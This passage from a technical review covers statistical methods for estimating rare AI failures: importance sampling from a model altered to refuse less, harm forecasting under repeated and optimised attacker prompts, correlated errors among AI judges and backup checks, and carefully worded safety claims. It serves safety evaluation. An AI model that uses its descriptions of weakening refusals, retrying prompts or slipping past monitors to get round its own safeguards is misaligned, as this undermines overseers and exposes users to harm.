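The method can correct for curvature in the tail, and for rare kinds of input if the training set contains them. Any kind of prompt that nobody thought to include remains a problem. The developer also has to score a deployment-sized collection of prompts during training, so the method saves effort mainly when the developer later needs many forecasts from small tests. The models trained in the experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

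### Sampling from an unsafe copy

An evaluator can use importance sampling instead of extrapolating. This means sampling in a way that makes rare failures common, then reweighting the results to correct for this. Off-policy evaluation uses the same reweighting. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt.

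1. Make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activations so that it refuses less often.
2. Sample answers from the copy, and have another model judge whether each is harmful.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.
4. Add up these weights and divide by the total number of answers.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy gives one half the time. In the simplest case, every harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 250 are harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or one in 10,000. An evaluator who drew 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

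In tests on five models, Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their estimates generally matched those from direct sampling, which used 10 to 20 times as many answers.

The direct samples also show that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model will answer harmfully if asked many times. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 random answers per request, the model had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

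The estimate is reliable only if the copy can produce every harmful answer the original might give, and does so often enough. Angell and colleagues ensure that it can produce them by mixing the two models' word probabilities. But with an equal mix, the weight of a 100-word answer could in principle reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. If the copy rarely produces some type of harmful answer, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low, as with the heavy-tailed weights in off-policy evaluation. They choose the copy's settings to reduce this problem, and let the original model finish answers the copy began, which keeps the weights from growing further.

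The method also requires access to the model's internal workings and relies on a judge that makes mistakes. The experiments covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering. The paper reports some estimates as low as five in a trillion, but direct sampling with 10,000 answers cannot confirm estimates far below one in 10,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing failures can itself be dangerous. The danger is small if nobody acts on the text a model produces, but serious if the model is an agent with access to real systems. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) obtains rare outputs without an unsafe copy of the model, by drawing a chain of samples biased towards the rare behaviour. Its experiments concerned the readability of children's stories written by a small model, not harmful answers.

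The usual measures of error for these estimators treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that can penalise underestimates more. The score also stays finite when an estimator returns zero, whereas error on a logarithmic scale would be infinite.

### From one prompt to all of them

A precise estimate of the probability of harm for one prompt is a poor guide to the probability for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. This ordinary rewording often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate rose from about one in a million to 19% for the most harmful of the 25 versions.

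They predicted the risk from new prompts by combining estimates from many other prompts. If F(τ) is the fraction of prompts whose probability of harm is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Using 30% of the rewritten prompts, they predicted this chance accurately for the other 70%. The test was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first. If they split the prompts at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request also had versions in both groups.

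### Persistent and adaptive users

Jones and colleagues' forecasts and this formula both assume that deployment prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as the test prompts. But real users repeat themselves, copy one another and learn from their failures.

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has a probability of harm above 10%. Among 100,000 independent prompts, there is a 63% chance that at least one is this dangerous. If the traffic instead comes from 1,000 users who each send 100 near-copies of one request, and the copies carry the same risk, the chance falls to 1%, but when a dangerous request does occur, 100 dangerous prompts arrive together. The expected number of dangerous prompts is one in both cases. Near-copies are a bigger problem for the test, because 1,000 prompts from ten such users contain only ten independent draws, and the ten highest scores might all come from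 one user.

A persistent user can get a rare harmful answer by repeating a prompt. If the prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Jones and colleagues' method counts one answer per prompt when it calculates aggregate risk, so it leaves out these retries unless prompts repeat as often in the test as in deployment.

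Adaptive users change the distribution of prompts, but an evaluator can allow for this if the change has a known limit. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if high scores are at most ρ times as common in deployment as in the test, the evaluator can forecast for a deployment ρ times larger. For example, a user who draws 25 prompts from the usual distribution and keeps the most effective one makes high scores at most 25 times as common, so the evaluator should extend the line to 25n prompts instead of n. This adjustment doesn't correct the forecast's other errors.

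There may be no such limit for attackers who invent new kinds of prompt. In the password game, the mildest kind of prompt never had a leak probability above 0.007, while prompts optimised by an algorithm exceeded 0.5 for 25 of the 40 passwords. When the test contained only the mildest kind and the deployment contained the others, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 5,000 instead of 57. Retraining the model with the same mismatch between test and deployment reduced the error about as much as before, but required examples of the attacks.

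The test and the deployment can be nearly identical by standard measures of similarity, and the forecast can still be badly wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum construct a case in which the KL divergence between the two distributions is close to zero, yet the highest deployment scores exceed the forecast by an arbitrarily large amount. Replacing about two in every n deployment prompts with a much riskier kind is enough to cause this.

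Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the prompts that people send. This would detect gradual changes in how people use the model, but it would not warn of an attack that succeeds the first time someone tries it.

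## How many independent observations does an AI evaluation contain?

An evaluation with 1,000 results rarely contains 1,000 independent observations. Benchmark writers often take many questions from one document or software repository. Evaluators often have several AI models grade the answers, but those models tend to make the same mistakes. If the evaluator treats all the results as independent, the error bars will be too narrow, and a system with several backup checks will look much safer than it is.

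### Questions from one source

Reading benchmarks usually ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended clustered standard errors, which social scientists developed for grouped data. If n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score, the clustered standard error is

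√(SE² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where SE is the usual standard error and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same source. If scores on the same source tend to be all high or all low, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The formula assumes that the sources are independent of one another.

Suppose a test asks ten questions about each of ten documents, and a model gets everything right on five documents and everything wrong on the other five. The usual standard error, which treats all 100 answers as independent, is 5 percentage points. The clustered standard error also includes the covariance between answers about the same document. There are 900 ordered pairs of such answers, and each adds 0.25 to the estimated variance of the total score, which raises the standard error to 15.8 points. Ten independent questions would give the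 same standard error at the same 50% accuracy.

Miller compared clustered standard errors with the usual ones on three benchmarks, using Anthropic models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, so about nine questions gave as much information as one independent question. On MGSM, which poses each mathematics problem in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so ten translations of a problem gave as much information as about 2.8 separate problems. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. These figures are from 2024, and the ratios may be different for current models.

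Repeating a question has limited value for the same reason. If the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, Miller's formula implies that asking 100 questions any number of times gives an estimate no more precise than asking 300 questions once each. When comparing two models, though, it helps to test both on the same questions. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them has half the variance it would have if they were tested on different questions.

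Clustered standard errors are uninformative when a model passes every safety test. Suppose an evaluator rewords each of 20 harmful requests in 50 ways, and the model refuses all 1,000 prompts. Every score equals the average, so the ordinary and clustered standard errors are both zero. The rule of three gives a failure rate of at most 0.3%, but only if the rewordings are independent. A safer approach counts each request as one trial, which the model passes if it refuses all 50 versions. Twenty clean trials then give an upper limit of 14%. This limit is valid even if the rewordings are closely related, provided the 20 requests are independent draws from the kinds of request that matter. It is probably too cautious, because rewording a request can greatly change its risk, as Angell and colleagues found.

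### Error bars for small tests

Many newer benchmarks have fewer than 100 questions because experts have to write and check each one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 independent questions, with true success rates drawn evenly from 0 to 1. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests were further from 95%.

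The problem is clearest when a model gets 20 questions out of 20 right and the usual interval again has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives:

- The Wilson interval includes every success rate p for which the observed rate is within 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n) of p. For 20 out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.
- The Beta-Bernoulli interval starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates on the results. It runs from 84% to 99.9%.

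They consider the exact Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice. For a safety claim, the extra width may be acceptable, because the 95% interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

Miller's correction is not enough when a small test has clustered questions. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that both the ordinary and the clustered intervals missed their target coverage. They suggest a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate.

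### Planning by number of sources

An evaluator with room for 100 questions also has to decide how many sources to take them from. Qiu (2026) measured the effect of this choice in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One experiment used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems in which each template has many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty and recorded how much a small open model's score varied between draws.

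| Templates × variants of each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, so it did not reflect the loss of precision. Results on two variants of the same template had a correlation of about 0.74. By the equal-correlation formula, ten variants provide about as much information as 1.3 independent problems.

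The method in the last column is similar to clustered standard errors and fails when there are few sources to compare. Qiu instead estimates the correlation from a pilot study on other questions, then widens the usual margin to match the effective sample size. The margin becomes 2.77 times as wide with ten variants per template. The correction restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the three designs that reused templates.

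Dependence was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, where the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random. Published results from ten earlier systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new system within 3%. When all 40 tasks came from one repository, resampling repositories gave 0% coverage, because differences between repositories can't be estimated from just one, while Qiu's correction gave about 95%.

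The correction did not work as well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where its coverage was only 76% with ten templates. Safety evaluators estimate a similar quantity, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts to misuse a model succeeds.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Using several models to answer or grade a question adds less information than it seems to, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this agreement may come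 from mistakes in the answer key, which would cause two accurate models to be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

An AI judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct, which makes its grading too lenient. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. In *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, Mouzouni (2026) found that a single call to an AI judge approved between 38% and 94% of incorrect answers, depending on the test.

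A panel of judges helps only if the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges.

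All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Multiplying their error rates, which assumes independent errors, gives about one such item in 25,000. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, even allowing for some items being harder than others. More complex ways of combining the votes narrowed such gaps between actual and predicted accuracy by at most 11%.

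People disagree on many of the items, so some of the "errors" are reasonable minority views. But the same panel was also worth only about two independent votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers.

The number of independent judgments depends on the panel and the task. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces the redundancy, but most of it remains.

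Agents can also share evidence. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a language model write reports on synthetic documents and combined them as if they were independent. The resulting range contained the true value 94% of the time with one report on one document, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document. Spreading the reports over 16 independent documents removed the problem. A method that merged similar reports was strongly affected by their wording and hardly at all by whether they shared a source, so an evaluator needs records of each report's source.

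### Multiplying failure rates

Engineers add backup checks because two checks should rarely fail together. Multiplying their miss rates gives the probability that both fail only if the failures are independent. Similarly, multiplying the success rates of a task's steps gives the probability that every step succeeds only if the steps succeed or fail independently.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested the same assumption on 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than independence predicts. According to Eckhardt and Lee's theory, this can happen without any shared code because some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program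 then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If the failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in 40,000, but they actually both fail on one in 400.

For two checks with the same miss rate p and a correlation ρ between their misses, the chance that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The table shows how many times larger this is than p², the figure from multiplication.

| Correlation | Each check misses 20% | Each check misses 1% | Each check misses 0.1% |
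|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.39 | 2.6 | 40 | 391 |
| 0.61 | 3.4 | 61 | 610 |

When two checks have correlated failures, a given correlation raises their joint failure rate by a much larger factor if failures are rare, as they should be in a safety system. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026), two classifiers rated the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic, and a third agent combined their ratings. The classifiers were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of records. Both were wrong on 13.4%, which is 3.53 times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent, and the correlation between their errors was 0.61. With the same correlation, two checks that each missed 1% of cases would both miss a case 61 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

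One classifier was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and the other compared each record with its nearest neighbours in the training data. Neither was a language model. Both learned from the same data and used the same features. When they disagreed, the system chose the more severe rating. As a result, in 91% of the cases where it still underrated a threat, the classifiers had agreed. A human reviewer called in only for disagreements would not have seen those cases.

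Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran a similar test with language models. Two agents worked in sequence on retail and financial tasks, and ordinary code, rather than an AI judge, scored the results. Each condition had 6,000 missions. When both agents used the same model, both failed on 36.3% of missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. When the second agent used another company's model, both still failed on 33.1%, compared with an expected 14.0%. The first agent's mistakes could have misled the second, but Bhardwaj and colleagues also found strong dependence between agents that never saw each other's work.

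Whether multiplying the agents' individual rates understates the risk depends on how the system uses them. If one success is enough, multiplying failure rates understates the risk that both fail. If both agents must succeed, multiplying success rates is cautious. In the same-model condition, multiplying gives a joint success rate of 38%, but the actual rate was 60%. When the task is harmful, however, underestimating the agents' success understates the danger.

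### Bounds that hold under any dependence

An operator who doesn't know how failures are related can still use the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. The chance that all the checks miss together is at most the miss rate of the best check, and the chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure rates. The table applies these bounds to three components that each fail 1% of the time.

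| Event | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three backup checks miss | 0 | 1 in a million | 1% |
| At least one of three necessary steps fails | 1% | 2.97% | 3% |

For a sequence of reliable steps, dropping the independence assumption barely changes the guaranteed success rate. For backup checks, it multiplies the guaranteed limit on the chance that they all fail by 10,000, and the second and third checks add nothing to the guarantee. Those checks may still make the system much safer, but their separate failure rates are not enough to establish that. The bounds also become useless for a sequence of unreliable steps. If four steps each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed success rate of the whole sequence is zero.

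*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of bound while an agent works. In its example, an agent removes private data from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends the merged file to an outside company. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, the second has a 20% chance, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time.

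1. Private data from the first file survives only if the file is sensitive and the tool fails. Under independence the chance is 9%. In the worst case, every failure of the tool affects a sensitive file, and the chance is 10%.
2. The merged file is sensitive if either part is. Under independence the chance is 27.2%. In the worst case the two problems never coincide, so their probabilities add up to 30%.

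A monitor that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would stop the transfer only if it used the worst-case figure. The gap between the worst-case figure and the one that assumes independence can be much larger. If the agent runs a removal tool with a 10% failure rate twice on the same file, and the tool misses the same data both times, the failure rate is still 10%, not the 1% that independent runs would give.

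Solko-Breslin and colleagues' system takes a fraction of a second on typical agent tasks because it tracks only pairs of events rather than every possible combination. In one comparison, a simulation that assumed independence failed to block 4% to 17% of the action sequences whose worst-case risk exceeded the threshold. The researchers generated the underlying probabilities at random, so these percentages measure how often the simulation disagreed with the worst-case bound, not how often leaks occurred.

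Long tasks make the worst-case bound less useful. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of containing private data, the worst-case risk is 100%, while assuming independence gives 63%. A monitor using the worst-case figure would block the agent even if the files were nearly always safe. Evidence that the risks are positively correlated can lower the bound. In the tests where all the files were positively correlated, a monitor that assumed independence was too cautious, and 39% of its blocks at the strictest threshold were unnecessary.

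### The price of dropping independence

Measuring how often components succeed together can narrow the bounds. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested four agents that used the same model on 717 missions. They placed confidence limits on how often each agent, each pair and each group of three succeeded, then found the lowest success rate for all four together that was consistent with those limits. With single agents and pairs, the guaranteed rate was 24.6%. Adding the groups of three raised it to 41.2%. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the missions.

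Fitting a standard model of dependence to avoid this loss can give false confidence. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two sets of three components, with the same success rates in both sets for each component and each pair. All three components succeed together 39.2% of the time in one set and 33.0% in the other. The fitted model assumes the first pattern, and data on pairs cannot show whether that assumption is wrong. When the second pattern was true, the model's 95% lower limit was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 runs, but in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the margin around the wrong value.

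Testing the complete system avoids the problem. If the evaluator records only whether all four agents succeeded, the same 717 missions give an exact 95% lower limit of about 50%. This is much closer to the observed 53.3% than the 41.2% limit from testing the agents separately. Mouzouni's method also treats the system as a single unit. The evaluator asks each question several times, ranks the answers by frequency and uses labelled questions to estimate how often the most frequent answer is acceptable. For GPT-4.1 on school mathematics, the estimate was 94.6%. Across all the models and tests, the 95% lower limits were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points below the estimates.

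| Method | Assumption about joint failures | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the components' rates | Independent | Understates the risk when backups fail together |
| Fit a dependence model | Follow the fitted model | Can become less reliable with more data |
| Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds | None | No credit for extra backups |
| Bounds from pairs and groups of three | None | Needs joint test runs, and the limit is still loose |
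| Test the complete system | None | Needs new tests when a component changes |

Even the methods that make no assumption about joint failures need test cases that represent future cases. The confidence limits also assume independent cases, and Mouzouni's method needs the labelled questions to be interchangeable with later ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that dependence between missions raised the variance by at most 16%. But their missions came from only six task generators, so even thousands of missions are weak evidence about other kinds of task.

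## How can a safety claim be checked and worded when its assumptions are in doubt?

An assessor can check the assumptions behind a confidence bound on an AI system's losses against the test record. Standard diagnostics can reveal a heavy tail or long memory but cannot rule out either, so the assessor should also prefer claims that need fewer assumptions.

### Checking the tail

The quickest check is to divide the largest loss by the total. If one episode in 10,000 accounts for 40% of the total, leaving it out would cut the average by about 40%. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* recommends plotting this share as the data arrive. For independent losses with a finite mean, the share tends to zero. If the tail index is 0.5, the mean is infinite, and the ratio of the total to the largest loss stays at about two on average, however long the test. Repeating the calculation with squared losses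 checks whether the variance is finite.

The share can fall too slowly to show whether the mean is finite. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, re-examined the death tolls of 72 epidemics, which Cirillo and Taleb had judged to follow a power law. Corral's power-law fit has an index of 0.34 and so an infinite mean. But simulated samples from a log-normal distribution with a finite mean of roughly 26 million deaths produced the same pattern of shares.

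The mean-excess plot uses more of the data. For each threshold, the assessor takes the losses above it and averages how far they exceed it. As *Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015) explains, this average rises with the threshold for heavy tails, stays flat for an exponential distribution and falls for light tails. For a power law with tail index α above 1, the plot is a straight line with slope 1/(α − 1).

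The highest points on a mean excess plot are unreliable because each averages only a few losses. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, simulated 50,000 draws from a power law with an index of 2. They left out the 250 highest points before fitting a line, which gave an index of 1.97. When they drew 100,000 values from a log-normal distribution, the plot resembled that of a power law with an index between 4.0 and 4.7. They also proved that if the mean is infinite, the plot approaches a random curve, so it cannot be used to check that the mean is finite.

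*A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (Klar, 2023) presents a plot that doesn't require finite moments. For each threshold, it shows the average, over pairs of losses above that threshold, of their difference divided by their sum. If the losses follow a power law, this average is the same at every threshold. Klar applied the plot to 40 windstorm losses that had already passed formal tests of fit to a power law. The implied index was 0.79 for all 40 losses, 1.26 for the 15 largest and 2.89 for the ten largest, which is strong evidence against a single power law.

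To estimate the tail index with the Hill estimator, an assessor divides each of the k largest losses by the (k+1)th largest, averages the logarithms of these ratios and takes the reciprocal. The result depends heavily on k. Weron, in *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, simulated 10,000 draws from a distribution with an index of 1.8, and therefore infinite variance. The estimates levelled off at about 2.85 for k between 200 and 400. Assessors normally take their estimate from such a level stretch, so they would wrongly conclude that the variance was finite. Only values of k below 50 gave results close to 1.8.

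Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways to decide where the tail begins. A high threshold leaves few observations, and a low one includes ordinary values that may be little help in estimating extremes. For summer rainfall in Padua, two methods gave the lowest candidate threshold, 13.6 mm, with 663 days above it. Another gave 47.6 mm, with 54 days above it. Belzile and Davison note that analysts often ignore the uncertainty this choice creates.

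Even when read perfectly, these plots describe only the losses in the record. If a kind of loss is too rare to appear in the test, the plots look the same whether it would cost a thousand dollars or a billion.

### Checking for memory

The assessor can check for dependence by comparing the variance of block averages at different block lengths, much as block sampling does to estimate H. Making the blocks ten times longer should cut the variance tenfold under short memory, but only by a factor of about 1.6 when H is 0.9.

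This method tends to underestimate long memory. The assessor measures how far the block averages lie from the average of the whole record, but slow swings in the data shift that average too. With 10,000 observations and a true H of 0.9, comparing blocks of 10 with blocks of 1,000 gives an estimated H of about 0.82. The assessor would then treat the record as equivalent to 28 independent observations instead of 6.

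Rea, Oxley and colleagues (2009) found this bias in simulations in *Estimators for Long Range Dependence*. When H was 0.9, the range containing 95% of the estimates was entirely below the true value for all but the shortest series. The bias is larger in small samples. In *A comparison of Hurst exponent estimators in long-range dependent curve time series* (2020), the same method's estimates averaged about 0.70 for series of 250 observations with a true H of 0.9.

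A process with short memory can also appear to have long memory. In an autoregression with φ = 0.9, the variances for blocks of 10 and 100 give an H of 0.69, while those for blocks of 100 and 1,000 give 0.52, close to the correct value of 0.5. But a record of 10,000 episodes contains only ten blocks of 1,000, and a variance estimated from ten blocks has a standard error of almost half its value.

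Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) tries to separate memory from trends. PhysioNet's *dfa* describes the main steps:

1. Convert the series into a running total, usually after subtracting its average.
2. Divide the running total into boxes of equal length.
3. Fit a straight line or a curve in each box and subtract it.
4. Calculate the typical size of what remains, as a root mean square.
5. Repeat for other box lengths.

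On a logarithmic plot of this size against box length, the slope estimates H for a stationary series.

DFA had only a small downward bias in the simulations by Rea and colleagues, but it can overestimate the Hurst exponent in short records. *On The Estimation of the Hurst Exponent Using Adjusted Rescaled Range Analysis* (2018) reports estimates of 0.59 to 0.61 for 128 simulated exponential values, where independent data should give 0.5. According to *Tempting long-memory*, DFA cannot reliably distinguish long memory from short memory in a finite record, and a straight line on a DFA plot does not establish long memory. The assessor should check whether the slope stays constant across ranges of box lengths.

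Researchers disagree about how well DFA handles trends. *Detecting Long-range Correlations with Detrended Fluctuation Analysis* presents it as a safeguard against trends that other methods can mistake for memory. *Revisiting detrended fluctuation analysis* (2012) argues that it adds uncontrolled bias and gives no general protection against changing conditions. *Comparison of detrending methods for fluctuation analysis* (Bashan, Bartsch and colleagues, 2008) recommends comparing several detrending curves and confirming the result with an independent method.

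However, independent methods may disagree. Rea and colleagues applied 12 estimators to 5,405 years of tree-ring widths and got values of H from 0.86 to 1.09, although a stationary series cannot have an H of 1 or more. More data may not help much either. Soulier (2009) proved in *Best attainable rates of convergence for the estimation of the memory parameter* that for some classes of series, the error of the best possible estimator shrinks only as 1/ln n, where n is the number of observations. Halving the error then requires squaring n, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.

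None of these plots can detect a factor that affects the whole test equally, such as a shared software version.

### Four forms of claim

The table compares four claims an evaluator might make after 10,000 independent episodes. The first and third assume a record with no losses, and the fourth assumes an average loss of $300.

| Form of claim | Example, with 95% confidence | Assumption about the tail | What it leaves open |
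|---|---|---|---|
| Failure frequency | At most 0.03% of episodes fail | None | How bad a failure is |
| Quantile | At most 1% of episodes lose more than the 84th largest loss in the test | None | How large the other 1% are |
| Mean under a moment bound | The average loss is at most $24.50 | The average squared loss is at most one million | Everything, if the assumed bound is wrong |
| Mean of capped losses | The average loss is at most $422 | No episode can lose more than $10,000 | Harm that the cap does not cover |

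The quantile claim uses only the order of the losses. On average, 100 of 10,000 episodes exceed the level that 1% of losses exceed. The number varies between tests, but in about 95% of them it is at least 84, so the 84th largest loss is at or above that level. This holds for any tail, but even the largest of the 10,000 losses gives an upper limit only for the level that 0.03% of episodes exceed, not for rarer losses.

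Dependence weakens all four claims. If episodes come in groups of 100, and exceedances within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the evaluator must use roughly the 46th largest loss instead of the 84th. Zhai and colleagues use a similar cutoff for prediction ranges and estimate the extra variation from blocks. That estimate is uncertain when there are few blocks, so they use a larger multiplier for the error margin. For ten blocks, it is 2.38 instead of 1.96. Block sampling is the safer choice under long memory.

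Of the four claims, only the one about a mean under a moment bound covers losses with no upper limit. Robust estimators can reduce its margin, but they cannot establish the moment bound.

### When a cap limits harm

A cap makes a claim about average loss much easier to support, but only if it limits the losses that can actually occur. The spending account from the earlier example, which never holds more than $10,000, provides such a cap if the bank enforces the limit, because the limit then holds even when the agent malfunctions. Instructing the agent not to spend more than $10,000 does not provide one, because the agent might not follow the instruction.

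A bounded scoring scale limits the recorded loss but not the actual loss. If an evaluator scores every loss above $10,000 as 1, a million-dollar loss also scores 1. Excluding extreme losses as outliers is worse. *Mean Testing under Truncation beyond Gaussian* (2026) proves that when extreme values are missing from the data, a test may be unable to detect a nonzero mean at any sample size. Suppose one episode in 10,000 loses 100 and the others lose nothing, so the true mean is 0.01. If the record omits the large losses, it contains only zeros, like the record of a harmless system. Scoring each large loss as 1 would preserve the failure rate but understate the mean as 0.0001.

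Even a real cap on losses helps little if it is far above the usual loss. In *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) studied events in which many power lines failed together, and found a tail index of 1.3 for the number of failures per event. They estimated that no event could exceed 5,000 failures; the largest on record had 1,540. A measure that added up the failures would still need 1,090 large events, or almost 12 years of data, for a standard error of 10%. A measure that added up their logarithms would need only 199 events, but it tracks the typical order of magnitude of an event, not the total damage. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) distinguishes "soft" from "hard" truncation. Under soft truncation, the cap is so high that losses rarely reach it during the test, and averages behave almost as if there were no cap.

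Capping the loss from each episode does not cap the total loss. If one fault affects 100,000 deployments at once, a limit of $10,000 each still allows a loss of $1 billion. If all deployments spent from a single shared account holding $200,000, total spending losses between deposits could not exceed that amount, however heavy the tail or strong the dependence.

### Completing the 10,000-episode example

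In the running example, the average loss over 10,000 episodes was 0.030 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the episodes came from 100 customer sites, with 100 episodes from each, and losses at the same site have a correlation of 0.1. By the equal-correlation formula, the effective sample size is

10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 917.

Putting 917 into Hoeffding's inequality in place of 10,000 raises the margin from 0.012 to about 0.040. (Tripling the original margin, as bank supervisors tripled VaR, would give only 0.037.)

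The margin of 0.040 comes from a rule of thumb, because a correlation does not fully describe how losses depend on one another. The correlation is also an estimate, and if it were 0.3, the same rule would give a margin of 0.068. If the evaluator somehow knew that the correlation was at most 0.1, they could use Bernstein's inequality to prove a margin of about 0.052.

The evaluator can avoid assumptions about dependence within a site by treating the 100 site averages as the observations. Each average lies between 0 and 1, so if the sites are independent, Hoeffding's inequality with n = 100 gives a valid margin of about 0.122.

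| Treatment of the data | Number of observations | Margin | Upper limit on average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes independent | 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.042 |
| Correlation of 0.1 within sites (rule of thumb) | 917 | 0.040 | 0.070 |
| Only the sites independent | 100 | 0.122 | 0.152 |

Now suppose a score of 1 stands for a loss of $10,000, which the bank enforces as the most the agent can lose in an episode. The observed average is then $300, and the upper limit is about $1,520.

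The claim also needs an expiry date. No formula gives the right one, since past data cannot limit future change. The evaluator has to judge how soon users, attackers or the software might change, and the claim should lapse early if a known change occurs. The full claim might read:

> We tested version 4 of the agent in 10,000 episodes, 100 at each of 100 customer sites. The average spending loss was $300 per episode. With 95% confidence, the true average is at most $1,520 per episode, counting every site equally. This assumes that we chose the sites independently and at random from those where the agent will work, and that conditions there stay as they were during the test. The customer's bank prevents spending losses above $10,000 in any episode. We make no claim about other kinds of harm, or about total losses if many sites fail together. This claim expires 90 days after the test, or earlier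 if anyone changes the model, its tools or its spending limit, or if the agent starts work at a new kind of site.

### Is such a claim strong enough to act on?

A developer could object that this claim is too weak to support a release decision, because its limit is five times the observed loss, it excludes many harms and it soon expires. A decision-maker who demanded such proof might never release anything, including systems safer than the people or software they would replace.

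The narrower margin of 0.012 came from assuming that the 10,000 episodes were independent, not from better evidence. The wider margin also shows the developer how to improve the test. Running one episode at each of 917 independently chosen sites would give a proved margin of 0.040 with less than a tenth of the episodes. For the existing data, a sharper inequality in Hoeffding's 1963 paper, for averages close to zero, lowers the limit from $1,520 to about $910 without further assumptions.

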